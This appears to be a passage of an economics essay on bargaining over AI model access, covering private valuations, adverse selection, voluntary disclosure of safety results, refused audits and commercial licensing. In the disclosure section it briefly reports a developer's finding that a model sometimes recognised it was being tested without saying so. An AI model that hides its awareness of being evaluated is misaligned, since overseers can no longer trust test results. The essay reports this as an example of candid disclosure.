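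Delay replaces the waste of missed deals with the waste of late ones. In the uniform example, Cramton's negotiators do worse on average than they would with sealed offers, although developers with costs above 0.57 do better. Ausubel and colleagues explain why the theorem still applies to any pattern of offers and counter-offers. If both sides discount the future at the same rate, a late deal is equivalent to a deal that happens only some of the time. Cramton's equilibrium is one of many that the same rules allow, so it shows what rational delay can look like but doesn't predict how long a particular negotiation will last.

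The kind of cost that waiting imposes also matters. If bargaining has direct costs, such as staff hours, a party may give up when it expects too little from the deal. In the extreme case where these are the only costs of waiting and the deal keeps its value, Cramton notes that delay can't convey anything and the talks end after one final offer. His earlier paper, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), found that the parties reveal information faster when delay is more expensive. In the uniform case, the side with higher delay costs is also at a disadvantage.

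Negotiations over pre-release testing involve both types of cost. An evaluator has to keep scarce staff free while it waits, and if the release date is fixed, a week of haggling over a four-week test removes a quarter of the testing time. This weakens the evaluator's position unless the developer also needs the evaluation before it can release the model. Slow replies are hard to interpret because a developer with nobody free to set up accounts looks much like one holding out for better terms.

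### Lost deals in the used-car trade

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a failed negotiation was a missed opportunity, because they don't know what either side would have accepted. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated missed opportunities using data on about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at six American wholesale auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies.

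Each sale began with an auction in which the seller had set a secret minimum price. If the highest bid fell short, the auction house telephoned the seller, who could accept the bid, give up or ask for more. If the seller asked for more, the auction house carried offers between seller and bidder, usually with two or three hours between calls, until one of them accepted or quit. Larsen inferred the range of buyers' valuations from the auction bids. He could only put bounds on sellers' valuations, using the bids they accepted or walked away from, so his results are ranges.

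Around 35% of the negotiations failed. Larsen estimates that in 17% to 24% of all negotiations, the two sides didn't trade even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These cases made up roughly half to two thirds of the failures. The lost surplus was 17% to 23% of the possible gains on cars from dealers, and 12% to 20% on cars from large institutions.

The theorem accounts for only a small part of this loss. For dealers' cars, the best possible unsubsidised procedure would have fallen short of full efficiency by 9 to 59 dollars per negotiation, while the actual bargaining fell short by 422 to 1,139 dollars. The unavoidable loss was small because buyers usually valued the cars more than sellers did, so the ranges overlapped only slightly. Larsen suggests that the rest of the loss may have arisen because alternating offers are inefficient, because the traders settled into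 an inefficient pattern of play, or because the theoretically best procedure is too complicated to use. As he points out, these problems still stem partly from private information, and they might disappear if each side knew the other's valuation.

The auction helped by selecting a keen buyer. When Larsen simulated bargaining between a seller and a randomly chosen buyer, the loss rose to between 39% and 45% of the possible gains. If sellers had made final offers, the total surplus would have been close to the best possible, but if buyers had made them, the share of negotiations ending in a sale could have dropped from 65% to as little as 27%. So the two kinds of final offer tie in the uniform example because of its symmetry.

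Bargaining power also varied within the market. In *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, Larsen and Zhang (2021) measured it by comparing what each side received with what it would have received if it had made a final offer. On average, dealers who were buying had about as much power as sellers, but sellers had much more when many buyers competed.

Larsen's percentages can't safely be applied to AI access, because cars have published guide prices, the parties pay in cash, and professional traders repeat the same kind of deal many times. Larsen had no other results from real bargaining with private information on both sides to compare with his own. He cites a study of ransom negotiations that found a loss of 14%, but with uncertainty on only one side. He also cites experiments in which people who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical limit. His study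 supports the narrower point that experienced negotiators can lose a sizeable share of the possible gains even when the theorem would allow them to capture nearly all.

### How well the theory fits access to AI models

The theorem does not apply if every possible buyer value exceeds every possible cost. If the buyer's value is between 0.6 and 1 and the developer's cost is between 0 and 0.5, both always gain at a fixed price of 0.55, so neither needs to report its exact figure or has reason to conceal it. Ordinary commercial access is probably close to this case for many customers, because serving one more costs the developer little beyond computing. Deep safety access is further from this case. The developer may fear a very expensive leak, and the evaluator may expect to learn little from a few days of work, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists.

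Even when a suitable fixed price exists, the parties may not choose it. Suppose everyone knows that the developer's cost is 0.1 and that buyers' values are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. Any price between 0.1 and 0.2 would cover the cost and be acceptable to every buyer. But a developer that can make a final offer will ask for 0.55, which excludes 44% of the buyers. This loss comes from the developer's market power and occurs even though the developer has no private information.

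Another exception is when valuations are either high or low, with nothing in between. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile deal goes through and no others do. Some access decisions may be roughly like this. A developer that already has a secure system for outside testing can grant access with little effort, while one without such a system might have to spend months building it. If intermediate valuations are possible but rare, a fixed price will miss some worthwhile deals, but not many.

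The theorem also assumes that the two sides' valuations are independent, which may not be true of access. A publicised security breach, for example, could make an evaluation both more valuable to the evaluator and more embarrassing to the developer. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade can be possible when valuations are correlated, but warn that the procedures such theories recommend depend in complicated ways on each side's beliefs and assume that everyone knows those beliefs. The theorem further assumes that the buyer knows what access is worth to it, which is doubtful when only the developer knows how risky the model is.

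Competition reduces the problem quickly. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, the amount by which each trader exaggerates shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, and the lost surplus in proportion to 1/*m*². A company that needs a capable coding assistant benefits from competition because it can compare several developers, but an evaluator that wants to examine a particular unreleased model doesn't, because only that model's developer can provide access.

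The failed deals in the uniform example would have created little surplus, which is somewhat reassuring. This is less reassuring for safety testing, because the deals with the smallest surplus for the two parties may include tests that matter a great deal to the public.

#### Repeated dealing

Developers release new models every few months and often deal with the same evaluators and government institutes, which gives them more reason to bargain hard in the early rounds. Suppose a public agency values each of three evaluations at 1 and makes one final offer for each. Knowing only that the developer's cost is between 0 and 1, it first offers 0.5. If the developer refuses, the agency concludes that the cost is above 0.5 and offers 0.75 next time. A developer whose cost is 0.2 would gain 0.9 in total by accepting 0.5 three times, but 1.1 by refusing once and then accepting 0.75 twice. An agency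 that foresees this will stop treating a refusal as proof of a high cost, and a developer whose cost is high will then find it harder to show that.

Concessions can also affect a party's reputation. Cramton points out that a seller that lowers its price may look weak and so encourage further demands. Similarly, a developer might refuse an extra week of testing that it could easily accommodate, because it expects every later evaluator to ask for the same.

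On the other hand, repeated dealing produces evidence. If an evaluator has handled several models without a leak, the developer has reason to lower its estimate of the risk. A developer that describes every release as exceptionally difficult to support will gradually lose credibility. Repeated dealing is therefore most likely to help when a private valuation depends on a fear that experience can correct.

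#### Several terms at once

The theorem concerns one good, while an access agreement covers many terms. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the classical model to two parties negotiating over two assets, which they describe as a minimal departure from it. Selling terms as a package can help. Suppose a buyer wants permission to fine-tune a model and a promise that the same version will stay available. Each is worth between 0.4 and 1 to the buyer and costs the developer between 0 and 0.6, with every value and cost drawn independently and uniformly from its range. At a fixed price of 0.5 each, each item sells 69% of the time. If the developer offers only the pair, at a price of 1, the pair sells 89% of the time and the average total surplus rises from 0.69 to 0.76. The pair sells more often because an unusually high cost on one item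 often comes with an ordinary cost on the other, which makes totals easier to predict than single items.

Packages can also reduce the gains from trade. If all the values and costs are between 0 and 1, as in the main example, selling two items separately at 0.5 each produces an average total gain of 0.25, but selling them only as a pair produces about 0.17, because the parties lose good deals that are tied to bad ones. Packaging makes sense when most of the terms are probably worthwhile, but a term that could be very costly, such as access to the weights, may be better negotiated separately.

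#### Bargaining without cash

All the rules in the table use payments to separate keen parties from reluctant ones. An evaluator that pays nothing can't show that it values access at 0.9 rather than 0.3 by offering more money. It can show this by waiting longer, committing more staff, agreeing to work on the developer's premises or giving up some freedom to publish, but these usually use up part of the surplus. Negotiations over unpaid access may therefore waste more than the theorem predicts.

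Where the parties do pay, the theorem's conclusion can depend on its assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it already has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and shows that two parties can then trade efficiently if their private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. A later version adds that sufficiently strong risk aversion, or a sufficiently strong effect of wealth on what people will pay, can also make efficient trade possible. A small company negotiating a licence that would use up much of its budget might fit these assumptions better than those of the original theorem. But the result shows only that a suitable procedure exists, and the parties would still have to find it and agree to use it.

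#### Who starts with the right

When valuations are private, the outcome also depends on who holds the right to access before talks begin. Ausubel and colleagues describe a related problem in which two partners jointly own an asset and one must buy the other out. If their valuations are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the partners can always transfer the asset efficiently as long as neither owns more than about 79% of it. Each partner might end up as the buyer or the seller, so exaggerating its valuation could hurt it. If one partner owns the whole asset, an efficient transfer can no longer be guaranteed.

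Today the developer usually holds the whole right to control access. If a law gave an evaluator unlimited access, the evaluator would hold that right instead, and the developer would have to bargain for every restriction with an evaluator who had reason to exaggerate the value of full access. By analogy with assets owned in shares, the parties might reach good terms more often if they started from a default of moderate access and the evaluator could ask for more and the developer for less. The analogy is loose, because access isn't held in percentage shares, and the evaluator and developer value it for different reasons.

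## When the developer knows more about the risk

Unlike in the examples so far, learning the developer's cost would often change what access is worth to the buyer, because the developer knows something about the model that the buyer does not. Its tests may have shown that the model invents sources more often than customers suppose, or that it can help to plan a cyberattack. A buyer or evaluator that knew this would value the deal differently. Buyers and evaluators therefore have to ask why the developer is willing to accept their offer, since the reason may be that the model is worse than it looks.

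### Adverse selection

George Akerlof described this problem, which economists call adverse selection, in a 1970 article about used cars. Sellers know which cars have hidden faults and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars find this price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

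The same thing can happen between one seller and one buyer. Suppose an asset is worth *s* to the seller, who knows the figure, and 1.5*s* to the buyer, who knows only that *s* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer always values the asset more, so a sale would always create value. If the buyer offers *p*, the seller accepts whenever *s* is below *p*. The assets sold are worth *p*/2 on average to the seller and 0.75*p* to the buyer, who has paid *p*. At a price of 0.6, for example, the buyer receives 0.45 on average and loses 0.15. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the buyer offers nothing, and an average surplus of 0.25 is lost.

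Better rules would not help, because no voluntary procedure can produce a deal in this example. Ausubel and colleagues show this using a result from Samuelson (1984), *Bargaining under asymmetric information*, and Myerson (1985) on what such procedures can achieve when only the seller knows the asset's worth. Selling an asset of worth *s* creates a surplus of 0.5*s*. But anyone with a worse asset could claim to have this one, and the procedure must pay those sellers more to keep them honest. The expected cost of doing so is *s*, twice the surplus from the sale. By contrast, when the two valuations were independent, the best rules lost only 16% of the surplus.

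The outcome changes abruptly if the asset is worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the seller. The buyer then gains on average at any price up to 1, so it offers 1 and every seller accepts.

This argument fits an ordinary licence only loosely, because a developer with a good model gives up little by serving one more customer. It fits better when the developer gives up something that is worth more if the model is good, such as exclusive rights or a copy of the weights.

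Safety testing can have the same structure, with danger in place of quality. Suppose a model has a danger score *d*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that only the developer knows. The developer loses *d* from a test, through delay and bad publicity, and a public agency gains 1.5*d*, since testing a harmless model achieves little. If the agency offers compensation of *p*, in money or concessions, only developers with scores below *p* accept, and their models least need testing. The agency gives up *p* for tests worth 0.75*p* on average. If it also counted the harm to people outside the negotiation, it might value the test at 3*d*, and would then offer 1, which every developer would accept.

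Even a rough inspection can make many deals possible. In the original example, suppose an inspector can certify for free that an asset is worth at least 0.5 to its seller, but not its exact value. Certified assets are worth 1.125 on average to the buyer. The buyer's best offer for them is now 1, which every certified seller accepts. Deals for the other assets still fail, but the certified deals recover three quarters of the lost surplus because the better assets create most of it.

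People often overlook adverse selection. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment in which 189 people had to bid for a company. Its shares were worth between 0 and 100 dollars to the current owners and 50% more to the bidder. Over 90% made a positive bid, and most bid between 50 and 75 dollars. They seem to have reasoned that the average share was worth 50 dollars to the owners and so 75 to them, forgetting that the owners would reject a bid below what the shares were worth to them. In a later experiment, 69 business students tried the problem 20 times, with real money and feedback, and only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

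Competition between buyers can make matters worse, because when they are all estimating the same unknown quality, the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most. In one set of auctions that Thaler reports, small groups of bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted, while larger groups lost $0.88 per auction when theory predicted a profit of $4.68. Construction managers, who bid for contracts regularly, did no better than students in similar laboratory auctions. The researchers thought the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked only in familiar settings, and buying a new kind of AI model is unfamiliar.

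### Why silence should give a developer away

So far the developer has had no way to prove how good its model is. If developers can prove this, those with the best models gain the most from doing so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that this can force nearly everyone else to do the same.

Suppose each developer has a safety score, evenly spread from 0 to 1, that it can publish for free and that outsiders can verify. Customers assume a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers. If only developers scoring above 0.8 publish, the silent ones average 0.4, so a developer with a score of 0.7 would gain by publishing. Once everyone above 0.4 publishes, the silent average falls to 0.2, and developers between 0.2 and 0.4 publish too. The average score below any cutoff is lower than the cutoff, so a developer just under it always gains by publishing.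 This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

If unravelling worked perfectly, nobody would need to force developers to publish test results. But unravelling requires that publishing is free and that outsiders know the developer has a result, think about what its silence implies, and act on that.

### When publishing is costly

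In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that a cost of publishing stops the process partway. Let this cost be *k*, which might include the value of the trade secrets that a report would reveal. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains that the developer at the threshold, *T*, must do equally well by publishing, which brings it *T* − *k*, and by staying silent, which brings it the average score of the silent group. With scores evenly spread from 0 to 1, that average is *T*/2, so

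*T* − *k* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*k*.

If *k* is 0.1, the lowest-scoring fifth of developers stay silent, and outsiders assume each of them has a score of 0.1. A developer with a score of 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after the cost of publishing, so it prefers to stay silent. If *k* is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

Developers as a group lose from voluntary publication. It changes which of them outsiders trust, but average trust stays at 0.5. Four fifths of developers lose 0.1 each, so the average developer ends up with 0.42. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to publish. An industry norm against publishing could therefore suit developers that don't yet know their results, although any developer that got a good result would be tempted to break it. The public may still benefit from publication, because others can use a secret that one developer loses.

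Critics often object that this model makes the cost of publishing the same for every result. Bad safety results may cost more to publish, because they invite lawsuits and show attackers where to look. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 0.2 for the worst score to zero for the best. The average cost across all scores is still 0.1, but developers with scores in the lowest 29% now stay silent.

The harm also depends on how much detail the developer shares. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer that cares most about secrecy may give evaluators only a general list of its safeguards. An evaluator with only this list can't easily tell whether the developer is protecting good safeguards or hiding weak ones.

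Publishing good news can also hurt a developer. If a test shows that a new training method works, rivals may copy it. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which firms sometimes disclose moderate results but withhold very good ones, because those would provoke a harmful response from someone else. A missing capability score might therefore mean that a model is unusually strong.

### When silence may mean ignorance

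Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect future earnings. He argued that outsiders may not know whether a manager has anything to publish, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose that a share *p* of developers have not run a particular test and can't prove that they haven't. With scores evenly spread from 0 to 1 and no cost of publishing, Dye's model implies that developers with results stay silent if their score is below

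√*p*/(1 + √*p*).

If a quarter of developers have no result, the threshold is 1/3, and developers who score below it stay silent. Half of all developers are then silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding a low score. Even if only 1% have no result, the lowest-scoring 9% of those with results can hide among the developers without one.

The model treats *p* as fixed, but a developer may be able to influence it by not running a test or not keeping a record. Requiring developers to run the test, or at least to state whether they have run it, would therefore make silence more informative, even if they did not have to publish the score.

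*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines Dye's and Verrecchia's explanations by giving each firm its own disclosure cost, which outsiders can't observe. A firm with nothing to publish is one whose cost is infinite. More uncertainty about costs leads to less disclosure when costs are generally low or when firms' values are very uncertain. Suppose half of developers can publish for free and the other half face a cost of 0.2. The lowest-scoring 14% of the first group and 34% of the second stay silent. That makes 24% of all developers, compared with 20% when everyone faces a cost of 0.1. Outsiders can't distinguish a developer with valuable secrets and a score of 0.3 from one with no secrets and a score of 0.05, because both stay silent.

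The same paper shows that everyone may disclose despite a fixed cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Silence then looks so alarming that even a developer with poor results prefers to publish. This could apply to catastrophic risks from AI, but only if customers or regulators penalise silence.

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. This variation helps explain why companies sometimes publish bad news, which simpler models do not predict. Smith suggests two other reasons: companies want to be known for candour, and they fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Either could help explain why AI developers publish some unflattering findings, such as Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

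### Refused audits and redacted findings

If no evaluator has published an audit of a model, the developer may have refused one, or nobody may have asked. This is Dye's problem again, and a right to report refusals can solve it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that no evaluator asked, and that evaluators publish the full score of any developer that agrees to an audit. The table shows what share of the developers asked would refuse, at different audit costs.

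| Cost of the audit to the developer | Refusals if evaluators can't report them | Refusals if evaluators always report them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 44% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The right makes the most difference when audits cost little. If an audit costs 0.1, outsiders give a developer with no published audit a score of 0.34 when they can't tell whether anyone asked for one, but 0.10 when they know it refused. Refusing damages a developer's reputation much more when outsiders know about it, so fewer developers refuse. If an audit costs 0.5, every developer refuses, and outsiders learn nothing about the model from a reported refusal.

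The right to report a refusal also changes little if outsiders already know about the refusal, or if nobody whose opinion matters to the developer cares. Evaluators may not use the right, because one that embarrasses a developer risks losing access to the next model. If evaluators report some refusals but not others, outsiders again have to guess what silence means. A developer may also refuse a demanding evaluator and accept a less demanding one, so a useful report of a refusal includes what access the evaluator requested and what the developer offered instead.

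The evaluator, rather than the developer, may decline an assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model. If the card had left this out, readers might have suspected that Anthropic had refused the test or suppressed a bad result.

If a developer can remove a passage without leaving a mark, readers won't know that anything is missing. A visible redaction shows that the developer has the information, but readers still can't tell whether the developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding an alarming result. Smith notes that companies often redact contracts in their filings to the US financial regulator, and thinks disclosure costs are the more likely explanation in these cases, because managers clearly have the information.

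An evaluator that has read the missing passage can say whether it affects the conclusions. Some contracts allow this through a meta-transparency clause, which lets an evaluator say publicly what it could not see or publish and how that limits its findings. An evaluator that never saw the material can report only that the developer withheld it.

### Arrow's paradox

An evaluator negotiating for a document has a similar difficulty. It can't tell what the document is worth until it has read it, and by then it has the information and no longer needs to offer anything in return. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962, and it affects anyone who trades in information.

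Suppose there is a 10% chance that an internal report reveals a serious fault. Reading it would be worth 20 to the evaluator in that case and nothing otherwise. The developer loses 8 by sharing the report if it reveals a fault, and 3 if it reveals only harmless trade secrets. On average, the report is worth 2 to the evaluator, so the evaluator will not make concessions worth 3 and never sees it. If there is a fault, the two sides miss out on a joint gain of 12. Raising the offer to 3 would not help, because only a developer with a harmless report would accept it.

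Companies that sell technology often let a buyer inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. This works fairly well if the buyer can profit only by using the technology, which the agreement forbids until it pays. It works less well for safety information, because an evaluator that has read about a fault will know which tests to run even if it may not mention the document. Evaluators face the same problem when they describe their test questions to win a contract, since a developer could use the questions to train its model.

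### Formal models of AI disclosure and auditing

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI. It treats regulation as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules lead people with private information to a desired outcome. The regulator chooses the rules, but model providers know things it doesn't. The revelation principle lets the regulator limit its search to rules that reward honest reporting.

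*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models how an AI operator behaves when an auditor isn't watching. The audits check machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example after someone asks a company to delete their records. In one version of the model, the auditor first announces how intensively it will inspect, and the operator then decides how thoroughly to unlearn. This version has exactly one equilibrium, which differs from the outcome when the auditor keeps its plans secret.

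A simpler example shows why announcing the inspection rate can matter. Suppose an operator saves 2 by not complying and pays a fine of 10 if an inspector catches it. If inspections always detect violations, an announced rate just above 20% is enough to make the operator comply. A secret rate deters the operator only if it guesses that the rate is that high. Both versions assume the auditor already has the power to inspect, whereas evaluators of frontier models usually have to negotiate for it.

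*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that those who make decisions with algorithms should not be left to choose what they disclose. Secrecy can protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming a system, but it can also hide harmful design choices. The paper therefore recommends rules that vary with the type of information, the audience and the context. Some information raises no concern about gaming or trade secrets, and disclosing it would be an easy way to show where closer scrutiny is needed.

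Verrecchia's model lends some support to this position. When publishing costs 0.1, four fifths of developers publish without being legally required to, but the fifth that don't have the lowest safety scores. Forcing them to publish would cost each of them 0.1, and outsiders would learn which score close to 0.2 and which close to 0. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm the least safe AI models could do to people other than their developers.

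## Licences between developers and commercial buyers

Most commercial buyers accept a developer's standard terms and published price without negotiating, and stop using the model if it disappoints them. Buyers negotiate when they are large enough to ask for a discount, or when they want a guarantee or right that the developer does not offer to everyone.

### Forms of licence

Under metered access, a buyer pays for each token it sends or receives. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) describes OpenAI's price list from January 2025, which resembled those of Anthropic and Google. Output cost more than input, and a model fine-tuned for a customer cost more per token than the standard one. Buyers paid less for text that they reused in every request and for jobs that could wait.

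A buyer on metered pricing can't always check what it is paying for, because the developer may charge for a model's chain of thought without showing it. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng, 2026) shows that metering can encourage a supplier to generate too much hidden reasoning, while a fixed price per answer can lead it to cut reasoning that the buyer would have valued. Feng measured answer quality, speed and token use for five model deployments on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and compared pricing methods for the three with known prices. Even when the average charge was the same, the pricing method affected which users bought the service and how much reasoning suppliers provided. Metering did better than fixed pricing when the extra reasoning was worth more than it cost, and worse otherwise.

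A buyer that needs steady speed can reserve capacity by paying for a set amount of computing, whether or not it uses it. Many companies buy access through a cloud platform, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, which resells developers' models alongside its own services. In custom fine-tuning, the buyer supplies examples and the developer trains a version of the model on them. Exclusive rights are rarer. Microsoft held the best-known ones, and for years was the only cloud provider that could sell API access to OpenAI's models. A developer may also release a powerful model only to selected partners, and governments may want to influence that choice.

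Small buyers have to accept the developer's price list, usage policy and limits on its liability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms also forbid customers to use the service to build competing models. Large buyers can negotiate discounts, spending commitments, notice periods, exclusivity and what happens if another company buys them. They may also seek exceptions to the usage policy, as military buyers have done. Bergemann and colleagues note that companies don't disclose the details of private deals, but expect the deals to resemble the public price lists, with discounts for scale.

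### Menus that reveal what access is worth

A developer that sets one price for everyone will lose some buyers and charge others much less than they would have paid. It can earn more by offering a menu of contracts, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. Buyers with a lot of valuable work will choose a high fee and a low price per token, which reveals a valuation they would not have volunteered.

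Such a menu is hard to design because buyers use models for so many different tasks. Bergemann and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if each extra token improves an answer by less than the one before, according to a standard formula. A single number, θ, is then enough to describe each buyer. In their main example, a buyer has a share *s* of all possible tasks and values accuracy on each at *w*, and θ = *w*√*s*. A buyer with every task and a value of 0.5 has the same θ as a buyer with a quarter of the tasks and a value of 1, so they choose the same contract.

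The developer sets the price per token at

cost × θ/φ(θ), where φ(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ).

*F*(θ) is the proportion of buyers below θ, and *f*(θ) the density of buyers at θ. The amount subtracted from θ reflects what the developer would lose on keener buyers, who could switch to a contract designed for less keen ones. If *w* and *s* are both evenly spread from 0 to 1, φ(θ) is (3θ − 1)/2.

In the example, each token costs the developer 0.125. A buyer with a θ of 0.5 pays a fee of 0.083 plus 0.25 per token, while a buyer with a θ of 1 pays a fee of 0.708 and gets tokens at cost. The buyer with the higher θ gains 1.42 from its own contract and would gain only 0.42 from the other. The buyer with the lower θ would lose money on the other buyer's contract, because the fee exceeds what it could gain from buying tokens at cost.

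The menu still offers nothing worth buying to the 56% of buyers with a θ below 1/3, although all of them would gain from some access at cost. A contract cheap enough for these buyers would tempt buyers who value access more to switch to it. The developer also earns about 10% less if it can limit only the total number of tokens than if it can also control which tasks they are used for. It therefore has a commercial reason, apart from safety, to specify what a buyer may do with the model.

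The same economists extended the theory in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026). In that paper, the best menu consists of committed-spend contracts, in which a buyer pays for a budget and divides it between types of token priced at cost. They find similar contracts in the pricing of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. They also consider competition from open-source models, whereas their earlier paper assumed a monopoly.

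### Sharing the revenue from an adapted model

Some buyers adapt a model and sell the result, so they and the developer both invest in the same product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this as a game between a generalist, which builds the model, and a specialist, which adapts it to a field such as law. The game has three steps:

1. The players agree on the share of revenue, δ, that the generalist will receive.
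2. The generalist pays *C*₀ to bring the model to a certain level of performance.
3. The specialist pays *C*₁ to improve it further for its own field.

The final performance determines the revenue, *R*. The generalist's payoff is δ*R* − *C*₀ and the specialist's is (1 − δ)*R* − *C*₁. If they fail to agree in the first step, both get nothing.

In the paper's illustration, the generalist builds a model with a performance of 21, which the specialist raises to 25. Revenue equals performance and the generalist gets 80% of it, so the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs. In one version of the game that the paper solves, each player's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes. If that is true here and each player chose the investment that maximised its own profit, the generalist spent 8.4 and the specialist 0.4, leaving profits of 11.6 and 4.6.

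The generalist and the specialist might not have agreed on 80%. A larger share for the generalist encourages it to invest but discourages the specialist. Laufer and colleagues compare six ways to settle the share, and the table applies each to the costs above.

| Bargaining solution | What it does | Generalist's share | Final performance | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
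| Powerful generalist | Maximises the generalist's profit | 100% | 26.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives both the same fraction of the most they could get | 61% | 23.8 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Vertical monopoly | Maximises total profit | 57% | 23.5 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Nash | Maximises the product of the profits | 55% | 23.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Egalitarian | Maximises the smaller profit | 53% | 23.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
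| Powerful specialist | Maximises the specialist's profit | 19% | 21.2 | 3.6 | 10.6 |

A specialist that could dictate the terms would still give the generalist 19% of revenue, because otherwise the generalist would build nothing and the specialist's own profit would fall from 10.6 to 10. The generalist would also share revenue voluntarily if the specialist could improve the model more cheaply than the generalist could. Laufer and colleagues offer the four compromise solutions as principles for dividing profit, and don't claim that companies follow them.

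Each player in this game knows the other's costs, so no deal fails because of private information. Sharing revenue is still wasteful, because each player pays the full cost of its improvements but receives only part of the revenue they bring in. If one company made both investments, it would raise performance to 46.3 and earn 23.1, whereas the two players earn at most 17.4 in total under any revenue share.

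#### Free-riders

A specialist may also sell the model without improving it. Laufer and colleagues call such a company a free-rider, and distinguish it from contributors, which invest, and abstainers, which stay out. A specialist that keeps a fifth of the revenue from a model with a performance of 21 would receive 4.2 without improving it. If its fixed costs are below 4.2, it will enter the market. It will free-ride if the first unit of improvement would cost it more than 0.2, and contribute if it would cost less. If its fixed costs are above 4.2, it will abstain unless it can improve the model cheaply enough to recover them.

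When there are several specialists, each can make its own deal with the generalist, even if another refuses. This weakens each specialist's bargaining position, because the generalist loses only one market if that specialist refuses, not its whole business.

The generalist can free-ride too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a similar model in which companies invest in safety as well as performance. If a regulator imposes a weak safety standard on specialists alone, the generalist may cut its own spending on safety, knowing that the specialists will have to make up the shortfall. In one numerical example with three fields, two were less safe under such a standard than with no regulation. Regulating both kinds of company avoided the problem. The result is theoretical, but a licence that leaves all responsibility for safety to the buyer might have a similar effect.

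### Hold-up

In the fine-tuning game, the players agree on a split before they invest and never renegotiate it. In practice, a developer can often change its terms after a buyer has built a product on its model, which economists call the hold-up problem.

Imagine a software company whose product will earn 10 if it runs on a particular model. Adapting the product costs 3 and the developer quotes 4 for access, so the company expects a profit of 3. Once it has spent the 3, the developer raises the price to 8. The company still does better by paying than by dropping the product, but it loses 1 overall. A company that foresees this may never build the product.

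The buyer's best protection is a good alternative. If the buyer could switch to an equally good rival model at a price of 4, and switching cost 1, the original developer could charge no more than 5. Designing a product to work with several models therefore has value even if the buyer never switches, but it takes extra work and may mean giving up features that only one model has.

Makers of coding assistants are particularly exposed because the developers they depend on sell coding assistants of their own. A developer also has subtler options than raising the price, such as reducing a buyer's capacity or withholding the developer's next model.

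#### Windsurf and OpenAI

In June 2025 Varun Mohan, the chief executive of the coding assistant Windsurf, said Anthropic was cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere or ask users to connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Cognition then bought Windsurf, and Windsurf regained direct access to Claude.

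Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access to Claude in August 2025. It accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms, which prohibit using the service to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The withdrawal was hardly a case of hold-up, since OpenAI had not built a product that depended on Claude.

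#### Cursor

Cursor, another coding assistant, had a custom contract with OpenAI and had worked with the company for nearly four years. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

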